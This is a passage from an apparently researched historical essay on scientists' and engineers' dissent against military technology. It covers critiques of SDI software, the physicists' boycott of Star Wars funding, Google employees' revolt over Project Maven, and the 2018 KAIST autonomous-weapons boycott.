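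McCarthy put much of his hope in proving programs correct. He noted that mathematicians could already do this for parts of programs and have a computer check the proofs, and he thought there was time to improve these techniques while others developed the weapons. The Eastport Study Group was closer to Parnas's view. It did not expect proof, AI or automatic programming to be enough on its own, and suggested using proofs only for small critical modules, such as the one that authorised the weapons to fire.

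### What deterrence requires

McCarthy's most effective reply, in *Computing for SDI*, was that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." A Soviet general planning a first strike could not count on the defence failing, even if the Americans seriously doubted that it would work.

This reply accepts most of what Parnas said about the engineering but disputes the standard he applied. The argument is strong for a defence added to the United States' existing nuclear forces, but weak for Reagan's stated aim, which was the standard Parnas used. Making missiles obsolete meant eventually relying on the defence instead of on nuclear forces. The reply also treats an imperfect defence as one that lets some warheads through, whereas Parnas was warning about one that might stop working altogether.

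By December McCarthy was questioning the critics' motives. In another draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he accused colleagues of "wishful thinking" for being too ready to believe that computer science supported positions they held for other reasons. He also argued that hardware had caused far more failures in the space programme than software, so there should be money to spare for extra work on software. He admitted that some of this rested on impressions from newspapers, and proposed a survey of past projects. However, a larger budget would not have made a realistic test possible.

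The charge of political bias against Parnas is weak, at least for 1985, because he had spent years on weapons software and gave up $1,000 a day. His politics seem to have changed afterwards. In the 1987 interview he called SDI dangerous, said he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, and said the programme had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself".

In the last essay, Parnas wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if SDI continued. Several people had told him that they knew the software was impossible but wanted the programme to go on because it might pay for good research. Such incentives help explain why a sponsor with a large research budget can usually find experts who approve, though they don't make the Eastport group's reasoning wrong.

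### The congressional study

In its spending law for 1986, Congress ordered an independent study of SDI from the Office of Technology Assessment, its technical advisory agency. Lawmakers specifically asked whether the programme could meet its software requirements. The agency put both Parnas and Seitz on its advisory panel and held a workshop with people who had built large systems, including Safeguard and telephone switches. The agency gave Congress a classified version of the study in August 1987 and published the rest in May 1988, after a long argument with the Defense Department over secrecy.

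The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time anyone used the system in a real war. It explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously, but gave no number. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of expected performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary. Under that definition, a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it destroyed 1,000 or fewer.

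The agency based this view partly on the traits that dependable large systems usually share: long and heavy use, a predictable environment, failures with minor consequences, stable requirements and well-understood predecessors. The telephone network had all five, Safeguard had the last two, and SDI had none.

It also argued that programmers would have to change the software whenever the Soviet Union found a new countermeasure, so the Soviets would partly control how often it changed. Experience with other large systems showed that repeated changes eventually introduce errors faster than programmers can remove them.

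SDI officials replied that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without complete tests. The agency also reported the view of Frederick Brooks, a leading software engineer, who had told the Senate that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce SDI's software. It partly accepted the deterrence argument that, because the Soviets could not be sure the defence would fail, the risk of a software collapse "might seem acceptable" for a small first phase. But it doubted that the United States would want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a system it had little confidence in.

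### Unbuildable or untrustworthy

Parnas made two claims that people on both sides often treated as one. The first was that nobody could build the software. He wrote that he could not do it himself with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect another 20 years of research to change that. The second was that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". A team might conceivably write a program that would work perfectly in a nuclear war, but still have no good reason to believe it would.

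The first claim was never settled, because nobody built the full system. McCarthy was right that no law of computer science ruled the software out. Parnas was relying on long experience, and others with long experience, such as Brooks, disagreed with him.

The second claim held up much better, at least for the defence Reagan had described. The Eastport group agreed that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, but thought engineers could gain enough confidence in the system by testing its parts. That depended on the parts failing independently, which an intelligent enemy would try to prevent. The Office of Technology Assessment heard both sides and reached a conclusion close to Parnas's.

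The claim weakens as the goal becomes more modest. Parnas wanted the kind of confidence people have when they turn the key in their car, and deterrence can work with less. Bowyer adds that a defence against a handful of missiles could have so much spare capacity that some failures would not matter. But the second claim was enough for a president deciding whether to rely on a shield against thousands of warheads. Even if the software is flawless, a president who cannot tell whether the shield works cannot safely give up the country's own missiles.

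### What the resignation changed

The resignation got wide coverage in the United States, Canada and Europe, and it gave reporters an insider to quote. Other computer scientists voiced similar doubts that summer, but none had just resigned from the Pentagon's panel. The issue was still in the news in 1988, when the Los Angeles Times' *The World* said the software might fail "the first and only time" anyone used it. The public dispute probably helped persuade Congress to ask about software in its study, since the request came within months of the resignation.

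The design changed too, but Parnas deserves only part of the credit. An official study of SDI in 1983 had already warned against designing the weapons first and adding the software later. The contractors ignored that warning, and the Eastport group repeated it much more forcefully. The group thanked Parnas as one of five people who had helped it, and by the time it reported, he had made the problem too prominent to ignore. In February 1986 the SDI office endorsed the gist of the report, calling battle management potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part that would delay everything else. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* shows that supporters of the programme adopted decentralisation as the solution. Parnas's critique had improved the plan and made it easier to defend, though that was not his aim.

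The goal also shrank. By 1987 the office was proposing a first phase meant mainly to disrupt Soviet attack plans, which might destroy from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them. Its orbiting weapons would not attack warheads in mid-flight, which made the software simpler. It is unclear how much the software argument contributed to this retreat, because the more advanced weapons were also many years from being ready. The office told Congress's researchers that it had never aimed for a leakproof shield.

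The grade is "changed terms", and Parnas deserves a modest share of the credit. The government did not cancel SDI on software grounds, and the later cuts to its budget had other causes. The smaller ambition was still in place five years after Parnas resigned. In its *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization still asked for more money, now on the grounds that defences could perform "many useful military missions".

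Parnas's resignation did not leave the Pentagon short of computer scientists, especially since some who privately agreed with him still wanted the research money. Physicists were by then trying to counter that temptation with a pledge to refuse SDI funds.

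## The scientists' boycott of Star Wars money, 1985–1993

In the spring of 1985 the SDI office began recruiting university scientists through a branch that paid for basic research. Many campuses were short of money, and close to 2,000 applications had arrived by August. Dwight Duston, an official in the branch, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* that he and his colleagues were "enthused by the overwhelming response of the academic community". The office had also used the names of MIT and the California Institute of Technology for a research consortium that only a couple of their professors had joined. The presidents of both universities objected, and the office changed the wording. Critics on campus concluded that anyone who took the money, even for harmless research, was helping to promote the programme.

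### The pledge

Two campaigns began separately that year. Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student in physics, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, started one at Cornell in May. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physics professors at the University of Illinois, wrote another petition, and the organisers later merged the two. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

According to the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, even one researcher who took part would "lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity" when SDI's sponsors wanted prestigious universities to help them win over Congress. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today (1985) that "no set of disclaimers" could cancel the endorsement each application would convey. The organisers hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting SDI. Kogut said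 in The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* that if scientists could slow the programme's growth, Congress would have time to reassess it and would then scuttle it.

The pledge spread quickly among physicists. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed. On 13 May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The total later approached 7,000, and more than 500 British scientists made a similar promise.

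The boycott was a more serious refusal than the one-day research stoppage at MIT in 1969, because signers pledged to refuse Star Wars money for as long as the programme lasted. The totals count every signature equally, though some signers gave up far more than others. A laser physicist might be turning down years of support, while a cosmologist would not have been offered any.

### The supply of researchers

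James Ionson, who ran the SDI office's science branch, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that most signers worked in fields "not germane" to SDI and that the pledge would have no effect. A spokesman added that the branch had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only 10% of them. At that rate, the branch could have lost nine out of ten applicants and still awarded all its grants. Another account dates a similar number of inquiries to the spring of 1985.

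Officials had reason to play down the protest, but Gronlund also conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". Universities were also a small part of the programme. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDI's director, pointed out that very little of its research was basic. Most of the work went to military contractors and government laboratories, which the pledge hardly reached.

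On the available evidence, the boycott had almost no effect on SDI's labour supply. It may still have lowered the quality of the applicants, since it was strongest in the best physics departments, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### What physicists thought

The number of signatures did not show what physicists in general believed. Those who didn't sign may have supported the programme, disliked boycotts, never seen the petition, or worried about their grants. That worry was reasonable. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, the nominee for Pentagon research chief, told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who were outspoken against the department's aims, "even for basic research".

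The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore hired a polling firm, Peter D. Hart Research Associates, to interview 549 physicists picked at random from the American Physical Society's directory. Because they were picked regardless of their opinions or willingness to protest, their answers can represent the whole membership in a way that signatures cannot. With 549 interviews, chance alone will usually shift a percentage by no more than about four points. Slanted questions could still bias the results, as could differences between the physicists who agreed to talk and those who declined, and the Union was a leading opponent of SDI.

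Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported in June 1986 that physicists considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%. They opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%, and 83% thought the Soviets could develop effective countermeasures. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about the subject. Hostility to Reagan did not fully explain it, since 47% approved of his general performance. The American public was much more hopeful, with 62% saying in a January 1985 poll that such a system could work.

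However, the physicists also favoured basic laboratory research on SDI, by 77% to 21%. This was awkward for the boycott, because the SDI office was offering to pay universities for basic research. A physicist could support the research and still refuse to let the Pentagon use a university's name, but the result suggests that many who thought SDI a mistake did not want to stop it altogether, which thousands of signatures on a pledge could not have shown.

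A rival poll shows how much the method matters. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States and got 530 replies, 461 against SDI and 20 for it. But he began his letter by calling the programme "doomed to failure" and said he meant to use the results to persuade Congress, so members who disagreed may have thrown it away.

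### The letter from the laboratories

Scientists at industrial and government laboratories could not easily join the boycott. They had little control over where their funds came from, and for some, pledging to refuse SDI money would have amounted to promising to resign. In March 1986 a group of them began circulating an open letter that scientists could sign without pledging to refuse the money. Its sponsors included five Nobel laureates, the inventor of the programming language Fortran, and J. Carson Mark, who had directed weapons design at Los Alamos.

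Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) complained that the administration was giving a false impression of "virtually unanimous support" among scientists. They wrote that making nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that a partial defence would escalate the arms race without ending reliance on deterrence. They asked Congress to limit SDI to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research" rather than end it, which was close to what the surveyed physicists wanted.

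More than 1,600 people, many of whom worked on SDI research, had signed by 19 June, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. By October, over 2,000 had signed. Ionson could hardly call SDI researchers irrelevant to the programme. The signers' modest request also made it easier for moderate politicians to appear with them, and two senators, the Republican Daniel Evans and the Democrat J. Bennett Johnston, sponsored the news conference where the signers presented the letter.

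About 90 scientists who supported SDI, half of them physicists, formed their own group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. Its acting chairman was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and its members included a former director of Los Alamos. The administration could therefore still find eminent scientists to endorse the programme, but it could no longer plausibly claim that the profession supported it.

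### The objection from academic freedom

Some scientists disliked both SDI and the boycott. Jack Ruina, a professor at MIT, had deep concerns about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" in pressing colleagues about what research to do and whose money to accept. Academics constantly judge one another's work, and he thought it would damage universities if they also began judging whose cause was just. For example, a young physicist who wants an SDI grant will soon need tenure votes, and in some departments most of the professors casting them may have signed the boycott pledge.

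The organisers answered that the money was already political. Kogut wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, which accompanied Ruina's article, that the overriding reason for the boycott was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely. The pledge treated accepting a grant as a public act, because the sponsors would use it to win votes. Siekevitz, a reader, made the point more directly in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*. He replied to Ruina that research funds result from political decisions, and that scientists should be free to refuse them and to tell their colleagues why.

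This is a good defence of refusing the money and of arguing in public, and Hicks's remark to the senators strengthens it. It is less convincing about tenure, since pressure from the Pentagon doesn't make pressure from senior colleagues any fairer. The better protection was that the pledge bound only its signers. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from campus but gave up the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, told Physics Today that he saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do SDI work. The large number of applications suggests he was mostly right, though some people may have quietly decided not to apply. Slayton's *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, similarly describes scientists who challenged military research on campus while staying in line with existing institutions.

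### Congress and the budget

The organisers had always meant to influence Congress, and Congress cut SDI's budget requests. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* gives the Pentagon's part of the budget. The Energy Department added a few hundred million dollars a year in the mid-1980s. American fiscal years begin the previous October, so Congress settled most of the 1985 budget in 1984.

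| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 79% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 70% |
| 1994 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 74% |

Congress withheld more than a fifth of the SDI request for 1985, before the boycott began. Spending kept rising until 1990, so through the 1980s Congress only slowed the programme's growth. But the share of the request that Congress granted fell noticeably for 1987, the first budget it settled after the pledge became national news. If Congress had granted the same share as the year before, SDI would have received about $400 million more. This roughly indicates how much money the scientists could have affected that year, though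 they were not the only influence.

In June 1985 the Senate rejected Senator William Proxmire's proposed cut to SDI by 57 votes to 38. On 5 August 1986 it set aside Johnston's amendment to limit SDI to $3.24 billion by only 50 to 49, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > Senate > Vote 557* (1986). A week later the House voted 239 to 176 for a still lower figure, and the final appropriation was close to Johnston's figure. Opposition had probably grown since 1985, but Johnston's proposed cut was also much smaller than Proxmire's.

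The senators who wanted cuts explained why in a May 1986 letter to the leaders of the Armed Services Committee. It began with 46 signatures and ended with 49, nine of them from Republicans. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Western defense -- and 'star wars'*, they proposed growth of 3% after inflation, where Reagan wanted 77%. They feared that SDI would take money from conventional forces, and they objected to its unclear goals, hurried schedule and uncertain relation to the ABM Treaty. They also wrote that the budget had "outpaced the progress in technology". Senate majority leader Dole replied for the administration's side in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986). His statement discussed cost, pace and management at length but did not mention scientists' opposition.

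The complaints about goals and technology overlapped with what scientists had been saying, including Parnas's warning that nobody could trust the software. The laboratory letter had been circulating for two months when the senators wrote theirs, so it may have influenced them. But the senators had formed their coalition before Johnston and Evans introduced the laboratory scientists to the press, and the politicians seem to have recruited the scientists at least as much as the scientists persuaded them. Johnston was still attacking SDI as "hype and flimflam" in 1988, when he wanted the money for conventional defences.

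Other pressures pushed in the same direction. Congress had passed the Gramm-Rudman law to reduce the federal deficit. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger and several rocket failures in 1986 cast doubt on a defence that depended on launching so much equipment. Many members also resented the administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow more testing. Kogut wrote that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members of Congress. That may be true, but he was one of the campaign's organisers.

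The cuts slowed the work. Physics Today reported in January 1987 that SDI's managers had shelved space-based lasers and held back most of the ground-based ones. A year later Reagan complained, in the Los Angeles Times' *President Demands That Congress Keep 'Star Wars' Alive*, that Congress had set the programme back "one to two years". In June 1988 congressional negotiators limited the programme's growth to 3% and demanded that much of the money go to long-term research instead of weapons for early use. This was close to what the laboratory scientists had requested, but the boycotters wanted the programme cancelled.

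### The study of beam weapons

The most detailed technical criticism came from a study that the Pentagon had encouraged. In November 1983, before the boycott, the American Physical Society authorised the study to examine directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. Richard DeLauer, then the Pentagon's research chief, hoped it would help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims".

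The study group included scientists from the Air Force and the weapons laboratories, and the government gave the group classified information. The society sought grants from two private foundations, so a physicist could have joined the group without breaking the pledge. Secrecy still gave the SDI office some control over the report. In December 1986 the office said about half of the draft was classified, and months of revision and negotiation followed. The society released the report on 23 April 1987, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987).

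*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and 14 colleagues, 1987) estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. The most advanced chemical lasers had exceeded 200 kilowatts but needed about 20 megawatts for even the easiest missile-defence task. Excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet pulses from excited gas, had reached about 10 kilojoules a pulse and needed at least 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times as much. Tracking, aiming and power supplies needed similar advances, and all of them had to work together.

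The group said that nobody yet had enough information to decide whether such weapons were possible, and that getting it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" even in the best circumstances. Reagan's officials had planned to decide in the early 1990s whether to develop them. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos answered the study with a more optimistic 70-page paper, which he and the study's chairmen debated in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987).

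The study was harder to dismiss than the boycott because its authors had seen the secret data and included people from the government's own laboratories. But they had not reviewed interceptor rockets in detail, and SDI's proposed first phase relied on them. The study's effect on spending is hard to find. Congress granted 69% of the next request, up from 67% the year before. The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* described many members of Congress as aware of SDI's "declining technical credibility". The study surely worsened that decline, but by then Congress had been cutting the requests for three years.

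### The end of SDI

The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the enemy that SDI was meant to stop, but the programme's budget did not fall steadily. Congress cut it sharply for 1991, then raised it for 1992, after Iraq fired Scud missiles during the Gulf War and lawmakers became interested in defences against small attacks. In July 1992 the Senate Armed Services Committee returned to cuts, voting to delay ground-based interceptors and nearly eliminate research on future space-based ones. Spring (1992) complained about these votes in *The Senate Armed Services Committee's About Face on the Missile Defense Act*. In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's Secretary of Defense, renamed the SDI office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to defence against shorter-range missiles.

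The grade is "programme cut or delayed". "Programme stopped" would be too generous because, although SDI's original goal had disappeared by 1993, missile-defence research continued under the new name with $2.8 billion for 1994. The boycott deserves a small part of the credit, and only for its effect on SDI's legitimacy. It made the profession's opposition visible and gave reporters a number to print. It probably made it somewhat easier for senators to vote for cuts they already favoured for other reasons. The laboratory letter may well have done more with far fewer signatures, because half the Senate was willing to support its request.

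The restraint on spending lasted little more than five years. In 1992 Congress was still granting less than the Pentagon asked for, but each year from 1996 to 1998 it gave missile defence more than the administration requested. Appropriations reached $7.8 billion in 2002, the year the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Missile Defense Agency, which inherited the work, sought $13.2 billion for 2026, according to Military Times.

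## Google's Project Maven and the KAIST boycott, 2018

The physicists who boycotted Star Wars money had little influence over the programme, because most of the work went to contractors who did not employ them. The dissenters in 2018 worked for the contractor, Google, which had signed a contract in September 2017 to help with Project Maven. The Pentagon had started the project that spring to speed up the analysis of drone video.

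Drones record far more footage than analysts can watch, so Maven's engineers used machine learning to help review it. People labelled vehicles, buildings and other objects in a large set of images, and a program learned from the labels to mark similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check. A Google spokesperson said the technology was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. Many staff were more worried about how the military would use the results, since better video analysis could also mean better targeting of drone strikes.

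Google also played down its part. According to Gizmodo (2018), the company claimed it was providing only open-source software, which the military could have used without its help. Academics disputed this in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published by ICRAC, a committee of experts on robotic weapons. They wrote that Google was also supplying engineering.

### The revolt inside Google

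Most employees outside the cloud division did not know about the contract until February 2018, when questions about it spread on internal message boards. Diane Greene, who ran the division, defended the deal at a companywide meeting, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. She also told staff at one point it was worth only $9 million. Later reports said Google expected $15 million at first and as much as $250 million eventually. Greene admitted in June that her figure had been wrong and said she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked.

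Earlier in the year, a group of engineers in her division, known to colleagues as the Group of Nine, had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed such features to compete for sensitive military contracts. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature. One person familiar with the dispute said the group had managed to reduce the feature's scope.

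Bloomberg noted that an air gap is not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have given the job to others, so Hölzle probably gave way because he sympathised with the engineers or wanted to avoid a wider fight. In 2013, when engineers threatened to resign over claims that Google had helped with government surveillance, he had taken their side. Larger protests followed anyway, and current and former employees said the engineers' refusal helped set them off.

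By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. It began: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." In the text reproduced by IT-Online (2018), they asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Signatures later passed 4,000, or about 5% of full-time staff.

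About a dozen employees resigned in protest that spring. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, and others objected to any military work at all. Several also complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. One realised they could no longer recommend Google as a place to work. Many of them explained their reasons in a document that circulated inside the company.

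### What Google gave up

On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract run out in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). People who heard her told Gizmodo she also said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes their account.

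The evidence that dissent changed the outcome is much better here than in most of the earlier cases. The executive who had promoted the Maven contract said at an internal meeting that the protest was the reason for ending it, and she had little to gain there by flattering the protesters. Google also gave up a project that promised revenue and that, cloud staff said internally, was speeding up the security approvals it needed for other government work. Without the dissent, the company would almost certainly have tried to renew the contract.

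Staff had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the company kept working on it for another nine months. The policy it adopted was also narrower than the one they had proposed. In its AI Principles, published on 7 June, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

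These rules might not have excluded Maven itself. Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to sort video by marking objects for a human analyst, and that surveillance of foreign battlefields violates no accepted norm. The principles also named no outside body that could overrule Google's interpretation of them.

In October Google dropped out of the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, the company said in a statement that it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The Group of Nine may have contributed to the lack of certifications, though Amazon and Microsoft were already well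 ahead in obtaining them.

Google's statement also suggests that it had reasons besides principle for withdrawing. The Pentagon wanted a single supplier, and Google said that if several had been allowed, "we would have submitted a compelling solution for portions of it" (Android Central, *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*). Aileen Black, a Google executive, told a trade publication that the company was "heavily pursuing" other cloud contracts, including at the Pentagon (Edwards, 2018). The protest made bidding for JEDI more awkward for Google, but the company might well have lost anyway.

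The Pentagon carried on with JEDI without Google, chose Microsoft in 2019, and cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon. Fortune (2021) therefore gives Google's employees too much credit when it describes JEDI as a plan they had "successfully lobbied to kill".

### Maven without Google

Maven also continued, and Palantir, a data-analysis company that already sold software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, became its main software supplier. The project grew from a tool for drone video into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sources and shows possible targets on a map. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that such algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

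In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion, roughly five times the most Google had reportedly hoped to earn. By then the system had more than 20,000 users. Google's departure may have delayed the project somewhat or reduced its quality in 2019, but the company had given nine months' notice, and there is no good evidence of a serious delay.

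The revolt may have helped to produce Google's replacements. Tiku and De Vynck reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that investors and executives in Silicon Valley's growing defence sector often describe the revolt as a turning point. These investors and executives have a commercial interest in presenting themselves as the patriotic alternative, so they may exaggerate its importance. But a company founded to sell weapons software attracts people who want to build it, and its managers have much less to fear from a staff petition.

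Google gradually returned to military work. In 2021 it sought part of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the multi-supplier contract that replaced JEDI, and in December 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four suppliers. Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2021 that Google's managers had been "caught flat-footed" three years earlier by a well-organised group that was smaller than the number of veterans and their families at the company. By 2024 Google was also selling a cloud with the air gap that the Group of Nine had refused to build in 2018, and the US government had approved it for top-secret data.

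On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its weapons pledge by removing the list of applications it would not pursue. In *Responsible AI*, the company instead promised to assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh potential risks" and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law. Managers would now decide case by case on work that the list had ruled out. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

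The company had also made another revolt harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that Google had learnt from the episode to crack down on internal communication. It shut down many staff mailing lists and its internal social network. She also said that layoffs, and companies' hope that AI might replace engineers, had further weakened employees' position.

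Maven's grade is "one participant withdrew", and the dissenters deserve most of the credit for Google's withdrawal. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) cites Maven as a case in which employee protests halted contracts. That is true of Google's contracts, but the programme continued without the company. Google's weapons pledge passed the five-year durability test because it was still in force in June 2023, but it lasted only another 20 months. This fits the paper's finding that success in 43 disputes over AI was often partial or reversible.

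### The argument about less careful suppliers

Maven's later history supports a common objection to refusal. If the Pentagon will get the software anyway, a careful company that withdraws may hand the work to a less careful one. The new company's engineers might test the software less thoroughly, or its managers might object less when the military wants to remove a human check. The protest would then leave civilians under the drones worse off.

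The objection can also apply to countries instead of companies. When it announced the 2025 change, Google wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security. On this view, an American engineer who refuses military work risks leaving the lead to governments with fewer scruples, whose own engineers may be unable to refuse.

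Google staff anticipated part of this in their 2018 letter. They wrote that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). They said Google was different because of its history, its "Don't Be Evil" motto and how closely it touches billions of people's lives. This is a good reason for Google to stay out, since people who trust a company with their email may not want it to analyse drone footage. But it doesn't address the worry about civilians, who gain nothing from Google's good reputation.

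Another reply was to try to get every capable supplier to refuse, which would have left the Pentagon with nobody careless to turn to. In April 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, started a petition calling on other companies, including IBM and Amazon, to refuse Pentagon work too. But companies are not equally exposed to protest. Belfield pointed out that Google depends on the goodwill of the public, while Palantir depends on a few large clients. The companies most likely to join were therefore the ones that already worried about their image, and the Pentagon needed only one competent supplier outside the group.

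A weakness of this objection is that it assumes a careful supplier can keep its influence after signing a contract. A company that can inspect how the military uses its software, and can withdraw it, may well prevent some harm. Without those powers, its only influence after delivery is whatever accuracy its engineers built into the software. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, said of the company's 2026 contract that "Google affirms it can't veto usage", as Nolan reported.

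Nobody has published a comparison of Google's work on Maven with that of its successors, so it is impossible to say whether they were less careful. The objection that refusal hands the work to a less careful supplier is strongest when the original supplier would have real control over use and its likely replacement is clearly worse. Neither has been shown for Maven. The protesters can fairly claim to have kept Google out of targeting for several years, but not to have made anyone safer.

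### The KAIST boycott

Another protest that spring seemed to succeed within a week. On 20 February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Jun (2018) wrote in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", meaning weapons that find and attack targets without human control. Twenty-five KAIST researchers were to work on a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, aircraft training and object tracking.

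Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, but apparently got no reply. After two weeks Walsh proposed a boycott. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams and colleagues, 2018), they promised not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until Shin gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

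The researchers announced the boycott on 4 April, and Shin gave the assurance within hours, the Taipei Times (2018) reported. He said KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". The signatories had called off the boycott by 9 April, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

The signatories had leverage that the Star Wars boycotters lacked. KAIST wanted to be a world-class university, and it could not replace Hinton, Bengio and dozens of other leading researchers with less famous colleagues who were willing to visit. The signatories also gave up very little, since none of them worked for KAIST or depended on its money.

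However, KAIST gave up very little. After the boycott, it listed the same four projects that Hanwha had described in February. The university said it would keep working with the company and continue its defence research, according to Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*. It did remove the news of the centre's opening from its website and began describing Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm".

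KAIST may never have planned to build the weapons the researchers feared. Later reports said the centre might be working on armed quadcopters, but Jun had mentioned quadcopters and AI-guided missiles only as examples of autonomous arms, not as the centre's projects. If Shin's denial was true, his promise required no change in KAIST's work, which would explain why he could make it so quickly.

The submarine was the hardest project to reconcile with the promise. Walsh called the university's answer a success, but said it was unclear how anyone could keep meaningful control of a submarine that was underwater and unable to communicate. The promise did not stop KAIST from writing navigation software, which is not itself a weapon but could guide an armed submarine as well as one carrying only sensors.

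The letter also did not ask for any right to inspect the centre or see its contracts. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who signed it, told Hsu for *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that the assurance was the best they could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself". He added that many signatories thought they would have to watch KAIST's work to see whether the declaration meant anything. Hsu's headline overstated the result, since nobody had terminated the project.

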